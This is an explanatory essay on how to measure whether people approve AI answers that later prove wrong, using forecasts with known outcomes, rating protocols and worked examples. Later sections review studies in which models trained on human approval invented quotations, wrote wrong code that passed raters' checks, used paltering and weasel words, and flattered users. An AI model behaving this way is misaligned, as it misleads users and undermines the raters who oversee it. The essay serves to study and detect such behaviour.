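The record of human forecasts is longer but still limited. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 people who forecast long-term risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, in 2022. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score them on 38 near-term questions, and it found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Their forecasts about later decades have not yet been tested.

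Some evidence suggests that more skilled people can forecast further ahead. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Nobody has shown that the same holds for AI systems over decades, and a good record at 300 days is weak evidence that forecasts about 2050 will be accurate.

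### Is forecasting a proxy for general reasoning?

If forecasting skill reflected general reasoning, a good score would also be evidence of a model's ability on all the tasks that have no outcome to check. Bastani and colleagues call forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence", because it requires a model to gather data, reason about causes and probabilities, and combine what it finds. Metaculus describes FutureEval as "a real-world measure of reasoning".

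The evidence for this view is that models that are stronger overall also forecast better. GPT-4 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131 on ForecastBench, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, had a better score of 0.101. Metaculus found that in the first four FutureEval tournaments, a bot's performance depended more on the choice of model than on anything else, and better prompts could not raise a weaker model to the level of the leading ones.

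Fewer direct correlations with other tests are available. The study of consistency checks found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so errors on the academic test MMLU accounted for about 30% and 14% of the variation in forecasting accuracy (the squares of the correlations). Any two abilities that improve every year will also correlate across models of different ages, even if they have nothing else in common.

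The opposing view is that forecasting is one narrow skill and that good results depend largely on search. Metaculus cites a live test of AIA Forecaster in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. If this was the system's 64-market test, where it scored 0.1002, the score without search was about 0.36. That would be worse than always answering 50%, so without current information the system must have been confidently wrong on many questions. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, says that AI's main advantage over humans is the speed and volume of its research, and that judgement matters less than the author used to think. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from PDF files.

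The language model may contribute nothing on questions about a series of numbers. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. A good score on ForecastBench's database questions may therefore reflect sound statistics more than reasoning about the world.

Both views fit the data, depending on which models are compared. When FutureEval's entrants used models of very different strength, the model mattered most. The effect of the surrounding software became noticeable only by autumn 2025, when 34 of the 39 bot makers whom Metaculus surveyed used a leading model. The top five bots with such software beat a plain version by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading models were then gaining about 0.9 points a month, so that lead was equal to roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. Forecasting scores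 are therefore reasonable evidence that a model belongs to a stronger generation, but poor evidence about which of two current models reasons better.

Chance may also limit what the scores can show. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. If little more is predictable, better reasoning would hardly change the scores. The essay still gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters, but it notes that leagues deliberately keep sport hard to predict. Sport makes up a large part of the market questions, so a plateau on those questions would not prove that reasoning had stopped improving.

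### From forecasts to medical advice

Even if forecasting were an excellent proxy for accuracy on every task, it might not show how often a model misleads people, because people's approval of a model's answers can rise faster than the answers' accuracy. A new model could forecast better than the last one and give more accurate medical advice, while the gap between approval and correctness for that advice grew. To infer that gap from forecasts, testers would need evidence that the gaps for forecasting and medical advice move together, which a correlation between accuracy scores does not provide.

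There are reasons to expect forecasts and advice to differ. Someone who reads a forecast knows that nobody has the answer yet, and a stated probability such as 70% is a reminder of that. A patient who asks about a drug assumes that the answer is known, and often can't judge whether the one given is right. A yes/no forecast contains only one number that can be wrong, while medical advice can be dangerous because it leaves out a warning, even if every sentence is accurate. Users' ratings may also have shaped the style of a model's advice far more than that of its forecasts, because people ask for advice much more often.

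Testers could check whether false approval of forecasts predicts false approval on medical questions by using medical questions that have an outcome, such as diagnoses that a laboratory confirms for every patient. They would rank several models by their false-approval rate on forecasts and again by their rate on the diagnoses. Assuming no ties, the two rankings would match completely by chance one time in six with three models and one time in 120 with five. A complete match with five models would justify some confidence in using forecasts to predict false approval of diagnoses. That confidence would not extend to treatment advice, because nobody can observe how a patient would have responded to the treatments they didn't receive.

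## Setting raters' approval against outcomes

Testers need to record what raters think of each answer before anyone knows the outcome, and later record whether the answer proved correct. In the closest precedent, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from models before and after training on human approval. Their questions already had answer keys, so they could mark the answers immediately. A live test follows the same steps, except that testers have to wait for the outcomes before marking.

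### From locked answer to comparison

Suppose a model is asked whether a central bank will raise interest rates at its next meeting. It answers "no" and gives three paragraphs of reasons. The testers save the whole response with proof of the date. They keep the first response, because picking the best of several would mix their judgement with the model's. They also decide in advance how to mark a hedged answer such as "probably not, unless inflation picks up".

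Raters then read the question and the response and judge whether the answer is correct. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer and argument about a long text. The researchers didn't tell them which model had written it, and no rater saw the same question twice, since a second look makes an error easier to spot. A live test also needs a rule about searching. Raters can't look up the outcome, but they may find a market price, and their approval would then partly reflect the traders' opinion.

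The raters also record how confident they are. Wen and colleagues offered five levels, from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. The levels matter because a user who is certain of a wrong answer is less likely to check it than one who leans towards it.

Payment can distort these confidence ratings. The researchers paid raters who judged computer programs $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the amounts were $4 and $2, and an undecided rater got $2. A rater who is 60% sure can therefore expect $5.80 by claiming certainty but only $3.20 by choosing 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage undecided answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities. Testers who want honest probabilities can pay raters according to the Brier score of their stated confidence. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has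 the best probabilities?* that such a bonus has to be proportional to the score, because a prize for the best rater would reward gambling.

The raters score the reasoning separately. They could use criteria like those in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), in which human raters scored 170 model forecasts on the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how the model combined that evidence, whether the forecast followed from the reasoning, and whether the reasoning accounted for the model's uncertainty.

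What raters see also affects what their ratings measure. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings from a forecasting tournament in which raters saw a forecaster's reasons but not the probability. This suits a study of reasoning, but testers who want to learn whether users would accept an answer should show raters everything a user would see.

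One rater per answer is rarely enough. In that tournament, two experienced people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.33 on average. At that level of agreement, the average of three ratings would correlate at about 0.60 with the average from three other raters, and averages of ten would correlate at about 0.83. Testers also have to decide beforehand how to combine the ratings. If each rater independently approves 30% of one model's wrong answers and 60% of another's, a majority vote among three raters approves about 22% and 65%. The vote exaggerates the difference, so it is simpler to report the share of individual ratings that were approvals.

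When a question resolves, someone who hasn't seen the ratings grades the answer using the rules written at the start. The testers match the grade with the ratings only after that.

### Why ratings must come before the outcome

If raters approved exactly the answers that matched a known outcome, the gap and the false-approval rate would both be zero, no matter how misleading the answers were.

Asking raters to ignore the outcome is not a reliable solution. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation with an 8% risk of death. Some read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. All of them then rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. Although the decision and its known risks were the same in every case, the average rating was about 1.8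 after a success, compared with 0.45 after a failure if the physician had made the decision and 0.90 if the patient had. Even participants who said that the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision higher after a success. Similarly, a careful argument that the central bank will leave rates alone may look careless to someone who knows that it raised them.

Once people know an outcome, they also tend to think it was always likely, which is called hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that participants lowered their probabilities again when instructed to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. Instructions can therefore help, but testers couldn't tell how much bias remained in each rating.

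Testers also can't subtract a standard correction for hindsight bias, because its direction can depend on what is measured. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. But they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it, the opposite of the usual bias. Because memory is distorted, testers can't rely on raters to recall afterwards what they had thought at the time.

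Raters should finish rating all the answers in a batch before the first outcome arrives. Otherwise they could learn from the early results which style of answer to distrust, and their later ratings wouldn't be comparable with their earlier ones.

### A worked example with right and wrong answers

In this invented example, two releases of a model each give 200 answers, and raters approve or reject each answer before its outcome is known.

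| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 120 |
| Right answers approved | 90 | 112 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong answers approved | 30 | 48 |
| Correctness | 50% | 60% |
| Approval | 60% | 80% |
| Approval–correctness gap | 10 points | 20 points |
| False-approval rate | 30% | 60% |

Raters approved 120 of the older model's answers and 160 of the newer model's, so the gap between approval and accuracy doubles. They approved 30 of the older model's 100 wrong answers and 48 of the newer model's 80, so the false-approval rate rises from 30% to 60%.

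The gap can also be calculated from the raters' two kinds of mistake:

gap = (wrong answers approved − right answers rejected) ÷ all answers

For the newer model this is (48 − 8) ÷ 200, or 20%. The two kinds of mistake can cancel out because one is subtracted from the other.

The newer model is more accurate overall, but 30% of its approved answers were wrong (48 of 160), compared with 25% for the older model (30 of 120). Someone who relies only on approved answers is therefore worse off with the newer model.

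In this example, with 200 answers per model, the 30-point increase in false approval is much stronger evidence that something has changed than the 10-point increase in the gap. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 44 points for the increase in false approval and from about 1 to 19 points for the increase in the gap, so chance could account for most of the increase in the gap.

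A better model can also have a higher false-approval rate because of which errors remain. Suppose raters approved 30 of the older model's 100 wrong answers. If the newer model corrected 20 mistakes that were too obvious for any rater to approve, and made no new ones, raters would still approve the same 30 wrong answers, but out of 80. The rate would rise from 30% to 37.5% although no answer had become more convincing. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Each question in their reading task had two possible answers, so on these questions both models had chosen the same wrong one and only their arguments differed.

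### When the answer is a probability

A single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, and a bad forecast can still favour the outcome that occurs.

In another invented example, events of a certain kind happen 60% of the time. A confident forecaster gives each one a 90% chance, and a cautious forecaster gives the correct 60%.

| | Confident (90%) | Cautious (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.01 | 0.16 |
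| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The confident forecaster's expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, and the cautious forecaster's is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, so the cautious forecaster is better on average. But the confident forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, so someone who checked only one outcome would usually pick the worse forecaster.

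The confident forecaster scores better only if more than three quarters of the events happen, and the chance of that falls from about 17% with 10 questions to 5% with 20. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 84 independent questions, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

That number is small because the confident forecaster is so far off. MacKay considers a forecaster who misses the true probability by only 10 percentage points on events with an even chance. This forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating a perfectly informed rival over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

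Testers must therefore compare approval with average scores over many forecasts. If raters approved 80% of the confident forecaster's answers and 55% of the cautious one's, and their Brier scores over several hundred questions were about 0.33 and 0.24, the testers could conclude that the raters had favoured the worse forecaster. They still couldn't say which of the approved forecasts were mistakes. Counting every forecast above 50% as a "yes" wouldn't help either, because the two forecasters would then have the same accuracy.

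Another approach is to ask raters for their own probability before and after they read the model's answer. In the 60% example, a rater who moves from 0.6 to 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.28 instead of 0.24, so reading the answer made the rater's forecast worse by 0.04. The average change over many questions shows whether a model's explanations leave people better or worse informed, and nobody has to classify forecasts as right or wrong.

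### Other reasons for a wider gap

A wider gap could mean that training has taught a model to win approval by misleading people. It could also have more innocent causes.

The questions may have become harder. Suppose raters always approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, raters approve 60% of all answers and the gap is 10 points, as for the older model above. If harder questions reduce the share of right answers to 25%, raters approve 45% and the gap doubles to 20 points, although the false-approval rate is still 30%. Harder questions can also raise the false-approval rate if errors on them are more difficult to recognise.

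In the worked example, greater difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because correctness rose from 50% to 60%. If the raters had not changed, that rise should have narrowed the gap to 6 points.

Raters may also have become less careful. If they approved 43% of the older model's answers without reading them and judged the rest as before, they would approve about 94% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The newer model's figures are 93% and 60%. Less careful raters could therefore produce almost the same figures as a more misleading model, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

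A third possibility is that the newer model answers honestly on subjects the raters know poorly. Suppose the older model replied "I don't know" to most questions about drug regulation, and raters didn't count that as correct. The newer model gives its best estimate and states its reasons fairly, but it is often wrong, and raters who know nothing about the subject accept what it says. False approval rises without any deceptive argument. The increase still matters because users are relying on more wrong answers, but the remedy might be a clearer statement of uncertainty or better-informed raters.

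In live tests, a single unexpected event can also make raters look gullible. For example, they may approve twenty well-reasoned forecasts that turn out wrong because of a sudden war. Testers should therefore check whether the gap between approval and accuracy persists when they exclude the questions the war affected, and whether it appears again in a later batch.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

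In the most useful comparison, both models answer the same new questions, and the same raters judge both sets of answers during the same period, in random order and without knowing which model wrote each one. Each rater sees only one model's answer to a given question. Hard questions and careless raters then affect the results for both models. If false approval rises for the older model's answers as well, the raters have probably changed, but if it is high only for the newer model's, the cause lies in its answers.

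Testers can check the raters' effort directly. Wen and colleagues recorded how long raters took and, when the answers were computer programs, how many tests they wrote and how varied those tests were. They also compared each rater's error rate on the two models to check whether a few gullible raters accounted for the whole difference. In studies lasting several years, testers could add a fixed set of flawed answers to every round. A rise in approval of those answers would suggest that the raters had changed.

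To account for raters' unfamiliarity with some subjects, testers can ask them how well they know each topic before showing them the answer, and have specialists judge some of the same answers. If false approval rises only among raters who don't know the subject, their lack of knowledge is part of the explanation. The model may still be misleading them, since a misleading argument also works best on people who can't check it.

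Testers can get a better idea of what persuaded raters by showing one group the complete response and another only the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in an experiment with 308 people. They prepared all the responses in advance and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, so testers have to measure the effect on each.

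The next table applies the method to the worked example. The figures for complete responses are repeated from above, and the figures for the answer alone are also invented.

| Share of answers approved | Answer alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Older model, wrong answers | 25% | 30% |
| Newer model, right answers | 72% | 93% |
| Newer model, wrong answers | 28% | 60% |

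Without explanations, raters treat the two models almost the same. The older model's explanations help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, widening the gap in approval between them from 45 to 60 points. The newer model's explanations narrow the gap from 44 to 33 points. In this example, the explanations account for nearly all of the rise in false approval.

A single combined score can hide such a pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved a measure of "appropriate reliance", which counts both accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice. The whole improvement came from people accepting more of the correct advice, and they were no better at overriding the wrong advice.

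If explanations do raise false approval, the next step is to find out which feature is responsible. Length is one candidate, because the tournament raters whom Karvetski and colleagues studied gave longer explanations higher ratings, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Testers can have someone shorten the newer model's explanations to the length of the older model's without changing the argument. In a related approach, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o write neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations and checked that the three kinds were similar in length and reading level. The extreme versions also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment couldn't isolate persuasiveness completely.

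None of these comparisons shows why the newer model's explanations are more convincing when they are wrong. Two releases usually differ in much more than the use of human approval, including size and training data. To test whether training on approval is the cause, a developer would have to compare the same model immediately before and after that training, as Wen and colleagues did with small open models. Outsiders can seldom do this with a commercial model because they have access only to the finished version.

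## What studies show about convincing wrong answers

Few researchers seem to have collected ratings of forecasts before the outcomes were known and then compared the ratings with the outcomes. The clearest direct test uses explanations written by people, while the evidence about explanations written by models comes mostly from questions that already had answer keys.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) provides material for a test with models. It gives probabilities and written reasons from three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, next to forecasts from Metaculus and, for six events, from experts. It doesn't include ratings of the reasons, but raters could still judge the reasons for any question that hasn't resolved. The companies made their forecasts between 16 June and 27 July, so some had up to six weeks' more news than others. Ranking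 the three would therefore be unfair, but testers could still check whether each company's better-rated reasons went with its better forecasts.

### Ratings of people's forecasts

Karvetski and colleagues used data from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the last season, participants on one platform rated the usefulness of explanations from another platform on a scale of 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. The analysis covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations. To correct for the difficulty of the question, the researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasters.

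The correlation between an explanation's rating and its forecast's accuracy was only 0.07. If both followed a bell curve, the better-rated of two explanations would belong to the more accurate forecast about 52% of the time. Luck makes any single forecast hard to judge, and even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. When the researchers averaged each person's ratings over at least ten explanations, the correlation rose to 0.40, which corresponds to picking the better of two forecasters about 63% of the time.

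A low rating was a weak sign of a poor forecast, but among the better-rated explanations, a higher rating was almost no guide to accuracy. The researchers sorted the explanations into nine equal groups by rating. Forecasts improved by 0.05 on the Brier score from the lowest-rated group to the third, but did not differ significantly within the middle three groups or within the top three.

The raters strongly preferred long explanations: the correlation between the rating and the square root of the word count was 0.62. They also gave factual detail more weight than it deserved. They hardly penalised extreme confidence, although it was the strongest sign of a poor forecast once the researchers had accounted for length and 49 other features. The raters may have missed this confidence rather than been impressed by it, because they never saw the probability, whereas GPT-4o saw it when scoring each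 explanation for extreme confidence.

GPT-4o scored the explanations on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as the use of past frequencies. The researchers combined the 60 scores into one, using the weights that had best predicted accuracy in earlier seasons. The table shows how closely the combined score and people's ratings each correlated with accuracy in the tournament and in a later experiment.

| | People's ratings | Score based on GPT-4o |
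|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2025 experiment, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The tournament comparison favours GPT-4o for reasons beyond the visible probability. Its score was fitted to accuracy, unlike the raters' judgement. The model may also have learned some outcomes in training, since the tournament ended eight years before its knowledge cutoff. The later experiment used questions that resolved in summer 2025, after that cutoff. In that experiment, people judged single forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o did. They rated how much each explanation helped them update their own forecasts, which may be a better question than how well it follows a checklist. But the experiment had only 24 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have affected the results for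 thousands of its 42,809 explanations.

Unlike models, these forecasters had not been trained on raters' approval, so the results show that approval tracks accuracy only weakly even without such training. Training a model on ratings like those from the tournament would strongly reward long answers and only very weakly reward correct ones.

Better-informed raters can share a forecaster's mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on long-term risks rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Superforecasters and subject experts clearly outperformed educated members of the public on questions resolved by mid-2025, but both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. If the two groups had rated each other's forecasts on these subjects, they would probably have approved many wrong ones.

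### Training a model on approval

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with models. They trained one small open model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, then trained both further with a reward that stood in for human approval. For the reading task, they tried two rewards, one modelled on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

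Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers, and ten students judged the programs. Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions, but approval and the false-approval rate both rose.

| | Rise in approval | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
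| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first version of the reading task, raters misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. They were also more often completely certain that a wrong answer was right.

The trained models' wrong answers had fewer obvious faults. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations with figures for the economic benefits, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater tried, and its code was harder to read. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the resulting models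 misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) challenges the experiment, citing faults in its code. The stories in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model during training. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The program that assigned the reward received none of the story. Training could therefore make the model's arguments more convincing but could hardly make its answers more accurate.

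The critics then repeated the version of the reading experiment based on Chatbot Arena preferences. They used a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward program the full story. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened stories with the newer model, correctness stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

In a reply published with the forum version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say that shortened inputs are common in training software. They withheld the story from the reward program on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable approach, but it doesn't explain why the model that had to answer the question saw only a tenth of the story. A developer would normally treat that as a bug.

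The critics didn't repeat the human ratings, so the original ratings still show that people approve more wrong answers when given arguments of this kind. But the reading results are now poor evidence that ordinary training produces such arguments.

The repeated experiment also leaves open whether false approval stayed low. The critics found that correctness didn't fall as the reward rose, but 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those were. Suppose false approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Out of 100 answers, raters would have accepted about 24 wrong ones before training (46.7% of the 51 wrong answers) and about 20 afterwards (70.2% of 28). Users would accept fewer errors in total, but each remaining error would be harder to notice.

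The programming result has held up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes with the trained model, even though on average they spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the study used only ten students and one small model, and the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

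A model that can change people's minds doesn't necessarily mislead them, because it may persuade them of the truth. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of different answers to a question, with or without arguments written by language models. Implausible wrong answers got higher average ratings when people saw arguments for them. But arguments for the right answer sometimes lowered its average rating, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it look doubtful.

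### Do people prefer the more accurate models?

Models that people prefer also tend to forecast more accurately. Karger and colleagues compared the ForecastBench scores of models from 2024 and earlier with their Chatbot Arena ratings and found a correlation of −0.68 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). On the fitted line, a model with 100 more Arena points had a Brier score about 0.03 lower. With the 17 models they tested, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.87, which excludes zero but leaves open whether the correlation is weak or very strong.

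The computing power used to train a model had almost the same correlation with its forecasting score (−0.67). Larger models were probably both better liked and better at forecasting, without users being able to recognise a good forecast. Arena users mostly don't ask for forecasts.

The correlation also compares whole models, so it can't show how people react to wrong answers. In the previous section's example, the newer model was more accurate and more popular than the older one, and people approved of its wrong answers twice as often. A series of such releases would produce the correlation that Karger and colleagues found.

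Preferences may also become a worse guide to accuracy once a developer trains on them. One of the two rewards in the reading experiment came from Chatbot Arena preferences, and training on it raised approval without making the answers more accurate. The shortened stories probably made that result much worse than it would be in normal training. Even so, a high Arena rating is better evidence about a model whose developer did not train it to win such comparisons.

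### Right answers with poor reasons

When the critics reran the original reading experiment without fixing its faults, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers and then argued for that letter. Each question had two options, so about half of the answers were right. A test that checks only the answer would count those as successes, although the model had usually not seen enough of the story to know which option was right.

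Checking answers against outcomes exposes an unsound argument only when it leads to a wrong answer. Suppose 40 forecasts rest on unsound arguments, but 24 of them are right anyway because the likelier outcome was easy to guess. Only the other 16 turn out to be wrong. The 24 look like good forecasts, and raters who approved them appear to have judged well.

Chi and colleagues therefore score reasoning separately from the answer. In some settings of their replay, a model must draw a causal graph, a list of dated events with arrows showing which event leads to which. The table gives the averages for six models, excluding questions that opened before a model's stated cutoff. In the first four settings, the models forecast from the midpoint between a question's opening and its resolution.

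| Setting | Correct answers | Key events recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no graph | 58.7% | not scored |
| Graph only | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search only | 68.8% | not scored |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 14.4% |
| Live web access | 88.8% | 10.5% |

The key events come from a second graph, which software builds from later news reports after the question has resolved. A language model estimates how strongly each event pushed the outcome one way or the other and how certain that estimate is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The key events are the five with the highest product of the two numbers. A forecasting model recovers a key event if its own graph contains an event with a similar description and a date within seven days. Since each question has five key events, the 9.8% means that a model recovered about one key event in every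 two forecasts.

This doesn't mean that 90% of the reasoning was bad. A model forecasting from the midpoint has to predict any later key event, and its timing almost to the week. Recovery was higher a day before resolution, when more of the events had already happened. In the last row, models had live web access after the questions had resolved, so they could look up much of what had happened. They gave the right answer 89% of the time but still recovered only 10.5% of the key events. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from the strict matching or the list of events, not from ignorance of what happened.

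The list has errors. Human reviewers checked 492 events and accepted 68%. They rejected 23% because the event was invented, had the wrong date or didn't appear in the cited article, and left the rest undecided. They didn't check every causal link or estimate of an event's importance. The method also relies on hindsight. The later graph contains only what happened, so a forecaster who sensibly gives a presidential veto a 30% chance gets no credit for considering it if the veto never comes.

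A correct answer is only weak evidence of sound reasoning. Comparing correct and wrong forecasts within the same setting is more informative than the percentages themselves, because the same faults affect both groups. With search and a graph, models recovered 10.8% of the key events in forecasts that proved correct and 8.0% in those that proved wrong. The gap was larger for sources, as 62.6% of those cited in correct forecasts also appeared in the evidence collected afterwards, compared with 48.0% in wrong ones. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash cited more relevant sources when it was wrong.

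Asking for a graph didn't make the answers more reliable. With search available, models were 4.4 points less accurate when they also had to draw a graph, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Chi and colleagues didn't ask people whether they found forecasts with graphs more convincing. If people do, graphs meant to make the reasoning easier to check could raise approval without making the answers more accurate.

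### Which misleading answers outcomes expose

Overconfidence is the easiest problem to detect if there are enough questions, because it worsens a model's average score however good its explanations sound. A persuasive but flawed proof is also caught eventually, as several were in First Proof, but only because expert referees read it.

Comparing a model's answer with the actual outcome reliably catches an invented detail only when that detail is the answer, such as a made-up election result. The model's invented quotations about open-access publishing only supported its answer. If it had used them to defend the right option, it would have received full marks when scored against an answer key. Testers have to check supporting claims like these one by one.

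Misleading wording can pass even that check. *Machine Bullshit* measured four kinds of misleading language on political questions before and after training on human feedback. After training, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") increased by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) by 4.1%. Testers can check an unverified claim once the facts are known. But a vague answer such as "some experts believe prices may rise" is compatible with any later price, and a paltering answer contains no false statement to mark.

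Selective evidence is harder to notice because a reader has to know what is missing. Some of the trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers quoted real passages, so raters who checked the quotes would have found them in the story. The outcome shows when a conclusion was wrong, but if a one-sided argument happens to support the right conclusion, the outcome doesn't show what the model left out.

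Flattery often concerns questions that no event will settle. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how such preferences can carry over into a trained model's behaviour. The first paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that models supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given. If two flatmates quarrel and each asks a chatbot who was right, each may get a satisfying answer that no later event will correct.

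Where a question does have an outcome, testers can measure what flattery costs. They could put the same forecasting question to a model twice, once from a user who expects the event and once from a user who doubts it. If the model would otherwise say p, but says p + d to the first user and p − d to the second, its average Brier score is

(p − y)² + d²

The flattery adds d² whatever the outcome, so shifting each answer by 20 percentage points adds 0.04, twice the difference between models in the earlier sample-size example. Testers can see the shift on the day they ask. They can also submit both flatmates' accounts of the quarrel and compare the replies. This would reveal that the model agrees with whoever is asking, but not which flatmate was right.
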